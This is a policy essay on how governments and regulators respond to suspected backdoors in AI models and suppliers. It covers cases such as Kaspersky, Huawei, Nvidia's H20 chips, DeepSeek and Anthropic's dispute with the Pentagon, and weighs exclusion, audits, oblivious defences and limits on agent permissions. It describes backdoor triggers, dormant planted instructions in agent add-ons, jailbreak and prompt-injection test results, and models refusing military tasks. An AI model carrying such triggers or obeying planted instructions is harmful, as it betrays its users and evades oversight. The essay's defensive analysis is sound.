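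However, a company that planned to sabotage a model would do better to sign the contract, keep its access and say nothing about its objections. Anthropic gave up valuable business and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Suppose that, among companies with these objections, half of the honest ones would state them openly but only a tenth of would-be saboteurs would. A saboteur would then be a fifth as likely as an honest company to speak up (a likelihood ratio of 0.2), so speaking up would be evidence against a plan to deceive.

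The comparison therefore depends on what the other suppliers privately think. Anthropic may be a greater risk than a company that has no objections, but a smaller risk than one that hides the same objections. The Pentagon can't easily tell which kind of company it is dealing with. If it excludes suppliers for objecting in public, the others have a reason to keep quiet, and it will know even less about them.

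A company's stated intentions are much better evidence that its models will openly refuse tasks than that they contain hidden backdoors. Anthropic has said which uses it opposes, and its models have refused requests from government users. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, whether or not it also justifies calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon can also test for open refusals by giving Claude and its competitors the same military tasks and counting how often each one refuses.

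## What regulators can do without proof either way

In the bank's lawsuit, the court has to decide whether the classifier contained a backdoor, and the bank loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A banking regulator instead has to decide whether lenders should keep using the model while nobody knows whether it has a backdoor.

The law often lets officials act on suspicion. In 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. It relied on a statute that covers any "known or reasonably suspected" threat to federal computers. A lower threshold of proof makes sense for such decisions because a court can award money for a stolen database but cannot undo the theft. Officials can also lift a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, although the supplier's lost customers may not return.

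Suspicion can't be enough by itself, since almost any model could contain a backdoor. An official who acts without proof should be able to answer these questions:

- How would the harm happen? "The model could contain a backdoor" describes no mechanism. "The vendor can replace the weights overnight without our approval" does, and the vendor can show that it is wrong.
- Is the likely replacement any safer?
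- Would a milder measure deal with the same danger?
- Has the supplier had a chance to reply, either beforehand or, in an emergency, soon afterwards?
- Who outside the agency can review the decision, and when will the agency look at it again?

In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amendment to the EU AI Act that combines several of these checks in one procedure. It mainly covers AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office, which supervises these systems, can open an investigation when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. It can then demand access to the system, order the company to keep its records and appoint outside experts. Before deciding against the company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. The company can see much of the file, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel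 a fine. If the AI Office finds no grounds for a decision, it must formally close the case. Otherwise, an innocent supplier accused of hiding a backdoor could remain under suspicion indefinitely.

### Excluding the supplier

Exclusion is the most drastic option and the one governments have used most often. Four well-known episodes differ greatly in how much evidence officials showed and in whether the supplier could answer it.

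The first example is the Kaspersky ban. According to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), an official gave Congress three reasons for the order. Some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let intelligence agencies compel the company's help and intercept its traffic, and antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects. Russia could therefore exploit access that the product openly had, without any hidden code or even the company's cooperation.

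The government had not shown that this had ever happened. According to Kaspersky Lab's court filing, the same official testified that there was no conclusive evidence that the company had facilitated a breach of a government system. The department gave the company about two months to respond, but Congress passed a broader ban in November 2017, about a month before the department made its final decision. Kaspersky Lab called that decision "a foregone conclusion" in another filing. Whether or not the department acted in good faith, a persuasive reply could not have saved the company's federal sales after Congress passed the ban.

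Kaspersky argued that Congress's ban was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. The court asked whether the burden on the company was so disproportionate to the stated purpose of security that this purpose looked like a "smokescreen". It decided that the ban was a reasonable response to a security risk, and that Congress did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences". The government had stopped only its own use of the software, and the company had not identified another product that was as open to exploitation. The alternatives Kaspersky proposed would either have left the risk in place or barely reduced the company's burden. For example, barring Kaspersky from future contracts would not have removed software that agencies had already installed.

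The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the allegations against Kaspersky were true. It used the congressional hearings only as evidence of what Congress had heard, and it never reviewed the department's order on the merits, because cancelling the order would not have helped the company while the law stood. In 2024, the Commerce Department went further and banned Kaspersky from selling its software to anyone in the United States.

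Britain learned far more about Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, before it acted. A centre called HCSEC examined the company's products for years. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* says that Huawei paid for the centre, but the centre's staff were independent of the company and the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre chaired its oversight board.

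The HCSEC Oversight Board's conclusions about Huawei worsened over time. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* found that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". By the *2018 Annual Report*, the board could offer "only limited assurance" about the long term. Its 2019 report described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering but did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) warned that future products would be difficult to manage safely until Huawei dealt with the underlying defects. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* says that one serious flaw was fixed before anyone could exploit it. In 2021, the board still saw "no overall improvement" over three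 years, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*, although Huawei had made considerable progress in some areas.

These findings gave the British government a reason to act that did not depend on Huawei's intentions. Anyone can exploit careless code, including criminals with no connection to China. Careless code also makes sabotage harder to detect, because a deliberate flaw looks much like the hundreds of accidental ones around it. Huawei was able to respond to the criticisms, and it thanked the board for them and promised to do better.

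In July 2020, Britain told its telecoms operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. New US sanctions, which would force Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, prompted the decision. Much of the background came from years of inspecting Huawei's equipment.

China's complaint about Nvidia had much less substance. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chip company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, the regulator was worried that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. These features would be a tracking device and a kill switch rather than a backdoor.

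According to TRT World (2025), the regulator cited two pieces of evidence: US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) traces the lawmakers' call to a bill that Representative Bill Foster put forward in May to prevent smuggling to China. A proposal to require trackers would have been a good reason to ask about future chips, but if anything it suggests that existing chips did not have them.

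Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". The regulator asked for supporting documents, which gave the company a chance to reply, but nobody outside could judge the exchange. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty. But within weeks, news outlets reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. The regulator had published no test showing a tracker or a kill switch.

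Most of the early restrictions on DeepSeek concerned its app, which sends users' data to servers in China, and not its model's weights. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app in January 2025 after the company said that European law did not apply to it, and Australia banned it from government devices the following week. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, once the company had changed its privacy practices. DeepSeek would have had no comparable way to end a suspicion that its weights contained a backdoor. A US defence law of December 2025 went beyond the app and required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems.

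The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests AI models for the US government, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* in September 2025. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their task. When testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Any attacker can exploit these weaknesses, and the centre did not report a hidden trigger. CrowdStrike found that a DeepSeek model wrote worse code for some politically sensitive customers, but thought it unlikely that anyone had planted this behaviour deliberately.

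The evaluation still supports a restriction better than a rumour of sabotage would, because it measured a specific danger and compared the alternatives, and DeepSeek or anyone else can test the same models. It also suggests limiting the restriction to uses that create the danger. If the concern is that agents obey planted instructions, banning the model's use in agents would address it, but banning downloads of the weights for research would not.

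| Episode | What officials alleged | Evidence they made public | Could the supplier rebut it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, US | Russia could exploit the software's access | Ties to intelligence, Russian law, how antivirus works; no proven breach | Two months to reply, but Congress acted first | Federal ban, upheld in 2018; sales ban in 2024 |
| Huawei, UK | Poor engineering that put networks at risk | Annual reports based on detailed inspection | Yes, by fixing the defects, over several years | Removal from 5G networks by the end of 2027 |
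| Nvidia H20, China | Tracking and remote shutdown | A US bill and unnamed experts | It could submit documents, but there was no published test to answer | A summons, then reported pressure not to buy |
| DeepSeek, several countries | Mainly data sent to China, later also security | Privacy terms; measured weaknesses from September 2025 | Yes on privacy, as in South Korea; hardly at all on hidden risks | App bans, one of them lifted; a Pentagon ban |

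None of these governments published proof that the supplier had planted anything. The British case was the strongest because it rested on defects that engineers had found in the product. The American case against Kaspersky had little such evidence but had a clear mechanism. China's case against Nvidia had neither when the regulator summoned the company.

### Security as a pretext

If governments may exclude a supplier without proof, they can use security as a pretext for trade policy or revenge. The Nvidia summons raises this concern because it came about two weeks after the United States had let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China, at a time when Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk raises the same concern, because a judge in California found that it was meant to punish the company's public criticism.

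Outsiders can check whether a measure fits the danger it is supposed to address, even though they can rarely see an official's motive. A ban looks suspicious if it spares other suppliers with the same weakness, would continue after the supplier had removed the cause, or goes much further than is needed to block the threat. For example, a chip in a closed data centre can't transmit its location or be shut down remotely unless a signal can get in or out. If remote control were China's only concern, its regulator could require buyers to isolate the chips from outside networks and test for unexpected signals. General pressure not to buy the chips would go beyond that concern.

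This check will not catch every pretext, because a government can have both a real security concern and a commercial motive. The Kaspersky court allowed for that by asking whether the security purpose was real and the burden reasonable, without requiring a perfect fit. It also let Congress deal with the most urgent threat first.

The main argument for precaution is that the harm may come before the proof. Shumow and Ferguson warned about Dual_EC in 2007, six years before leaks persuaded most people that it had a backdoor. A company that switched to another random number generator then paid little and did not need to decide whether the NSA had cheated. If the NSA was using the backdoor, waiting for proof would have left a company's secrets exposed for those six years.

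That example supports light precautions much more than severe ones. As in court, the evidence required should depend on the harm a mistake would do, so an official can require a change of settings on weak evidence but needs much stronger evidence to ruin a company. A government also imposes a smaller burden when it stops using a product than when it forbids everyone else to buy it. If officials exclude a supplier, an expiry date on the ban would force them to check whether the mechanism still exists. The Kaspersky court did not require one, reasoning that it would have protected federal computers less well. But an agency can renew a ban that is still needed, so the extra risk should be small.

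### Requiring tests and records

A regulator can require evidence about the model instead of choosing between accepting the supplier's word and banning the model. The main example is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change how a system behaves or what it is used for. Where appropriate, the systems' makers must take measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including those that manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)".

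The bank's trainer would come under this article if it sold the classifier in Europe, because the act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* adds that the bank itself would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the classifier. But Article 15 does not apply yet, because the July 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A classifier already in use by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

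The phrase "unauthorised third parties" does not cover a trainer who plants a backdoor in its own classifier. The list of attacks does not repeat the phrase, so a regulator could argue that the list covers a trainer's own employee who poisons the data. The article also requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life and to be as resilient as possible against errors and faults. A classifier that approves anyone whose payments end in certain digits fails that requirement, whoever is responsible.

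That second route is useful because, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, unexpected outputs can have hostile or innocent causes, and officials often can't tell which. Under either paragraph, the regulator can order the trainer to fix the behaviour and leave the question of intent to a court.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires protections appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, not proof that a model has no backdoor. Makers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but they don't have to state how many planted backdoors their tests would catch. A buyer would learn much more about the risk of a backdoor from that second figure. The European Commission is supposed to encourage better ways to measure accuracy and robustness, and it could include detection rates among them.

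The United States is relying on voluntary audits. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

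An auditor can't truthfully certify that a model is free of backdoors. A truthful certificate would need to contain:

- **The model.** A fingerprint of the weights, so that a buyer can check that the certificate belongs to the copy it received. Any update needs a new certificate.
- **The tests and how well they work.** Suppose the auditor's scanner flagged 18 of 20 backdoored models and none of 20 clean ones in a blind trial. The certificate should give the range as well as the score. With 95 per cent confidence, the detection rate is at least 72 per cent on backdoors like those in the trial, and the false-positive rate is at most 14 per cent.
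- **The records.** Which parts of the training the auditor replayed, who supplied the random numbers, and who could change the weights.
- **What the tests would miss.** At least backdoors protected by cryptography, those designed to evade the scanner, and triggers outside the kinds of input tested.

The Huawei reports suggest that a modestly worded audit can still have an effect, though auditors may fear that nobody will pay for one. When the wording changed from "sufficiently mitigated" to "only limited assurance", operators and ministers learned that something had gone wrong, without any accusation of sabotage. They took the change seriously partly because Huawei funded the inspections but did not control the board that reported on them. If a company can choose its own auditor and replace one who writes "limited assurance", its audit reports will be less credible unless someone else approves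 the choice.

Testing has drawbacks too. Even a good scanner will wrongly flag some honest models, so a flag should lead to a closer inspection, not a ban. Small suppliers would also find a blind trial expensive, and a buyer might mistake a certificate for a guarantee. Requiring records is cheaper if the trainer keeps them from the start, and the records stay useful if someone later finds a trigger.

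### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A regulator or buyer can also try to make any backdoor harmless without finding out whether one exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is sometimes possible even for undetectable backdoors. They compare the approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

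Suppose the bank's model sets a credit limit in dollars instead of approving or refusing, and that the correct limit is close to a linear function of the numbers in the application. A customer submits an application that may contain a trigger. The bank does not show it to the model. It takes these steps:

1. It picks a random point among all possible applications and draws a straight line from the customer's application through that point.
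2. It picks a second point on the line, using a rule that makes this point, taken alone, look like a random application too.
3. It asks the model for the credit limit at both points and extends the straight line between the two answers back to the customer's application.
4. It repeats this many times and takes the median.

The trainer may have corrupted the model's answer to the customer's application, but the bank never queries the model on that application. To corrupt the result, the trainer would have to make the model wrong on a noticeable share of random applications, and the bank would discover this by testing the model's accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues' method therefore doesn't assume that the trainer is honest. It requires only queries to the model, so it also works for a bank that can't inspect the model's internals.

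The method requires strong assumptions about lending. The correct answers have to follow a simple pattern, such as a linear function or a low-degree polynomial, and the basic proof assumes that applications are spread evenly over a known range. Small errors also grow as the bank extends the line. For an application with *n* numbers, the theorem guarantees a result within *δ* of the correct answer only if the model is normally accurate to within *δ*/(20*n*). With ten numbers and a tolerance of $1,000, the model would have to be accurate to within $5 on nearly all random applications. A dishonest trainer could still shift the result by up to $1,000.

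A different method works for some yes-or-no decisions, including those that a shallow decision tree can make. It queries the model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their weights from fresh, correctly labelled examples. This produces a new classifier that does not depend on the trainer's choices. But for a tree six questions deep, the theorem applies only if the model is wrong on no more than about one in 147,000 random inputs. Few lenders could meet that condition, because people with identical applications do not all repay.

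No method of this kind can work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, querying a suspect model teaches the bank little more than ordinary examples would, so the bank might as well train its own model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the results do not cover removing a backdoor from a large language model, whose correct outputs do not resemble a low-degree polynomial. For now, a regulator could reasonably ask whether a simple scoring model meets the conditions, but could not require the method in general.

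A cruder approach is to change the input slightly before it reaches the model. If the trigger is a signature hidden in the last digits of an applicant's payments, rounding every payment to the nearest $10 destroys it and should hardly affect decisions made without the backdoor. Similarly, having another program reword each message works against a trigger that is a fixed phrase. This approach fails if the trigger survives the change, as a date, a topic or a pattern in the larger digits might.

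Randomised smoothing is a more systematic version. The defender runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer. This helps against natural adversarial examples because the model is usually right about most of the nearby inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that it is not an effective defence against a deliberate backdoor, because the trainer can corrupt the model's answers on all the inputs near a chosen application, making the majority wrong too, with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. They also cite work showing that an attacker can defeat smoothing by poisoning an honest trainer's data.

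### Restricting what an AI agent may do

For AI agents, limits on permissions are more practical than any of these methods. Minnich and colleagues warn that a poisoned checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands, but Matsuoka argues that a planted instruction may be harmless if the agent has no authority to carry it out. An agent that can't write to a database can't delete it, and a model on an isolated network can't send data to its maker, whatever its weights contain.

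Matsuoka imagines a company that uses the same agent on its developers' laptops, in its testing systems and in its cloud accounts. An add-on contains a dormant rule that an ordinary-looking email activates months later. Agents that can only draft text pass the message on, while those with the right passwords delete the company's files. If the same passwords also open the backups, the company can't recover. Scanning the model's weights would not have helped, because the rule was in the add-on. Separate passwords for the backups would have limited the damage wherever the rule was hidden.

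Limits on how agents contact each other also matter. In a worked example with invented numbers, Matsuoka considers two groups of agents that can infect each other with a planted instruction. Neither group could sustain the infection alone, but together they make new infections grow by a factor of 1.092 each round. Isolating the agents from outside messages and controlling what they store reduces the factor to 0.381. Starting from 100 newly infected agents, the tenth round would bring roughly 240 new infections without these controls and practically none with them.

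Such limits are politically easier than exclusion because a regulator can apply them to every supplier without accusing anyone. They also protect against accidental flaws and against attackers who trick a model that has no backdoor. An agent that must ask a person before each payment or deletion saves its users less work, but regulators can reduce this burden by restricting only actions that are hard to reverse.

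Restricting permissions helps less when the model's answer itself causes the harm. The bank's classifier needs no passwords to approve a bad loan. The bank could still let it decide only loans below $5,000, send larger ones to staff and cap the total it may approve in a day. If the cap is $200,000 and staff review the approvals every five working days, a backdoor could cost the bank at most $1 million before someone has a chance to notice. The trainer's customers could still collect small loans, and the bank would have to pay staff to do some of the work it bought the classifier to do.
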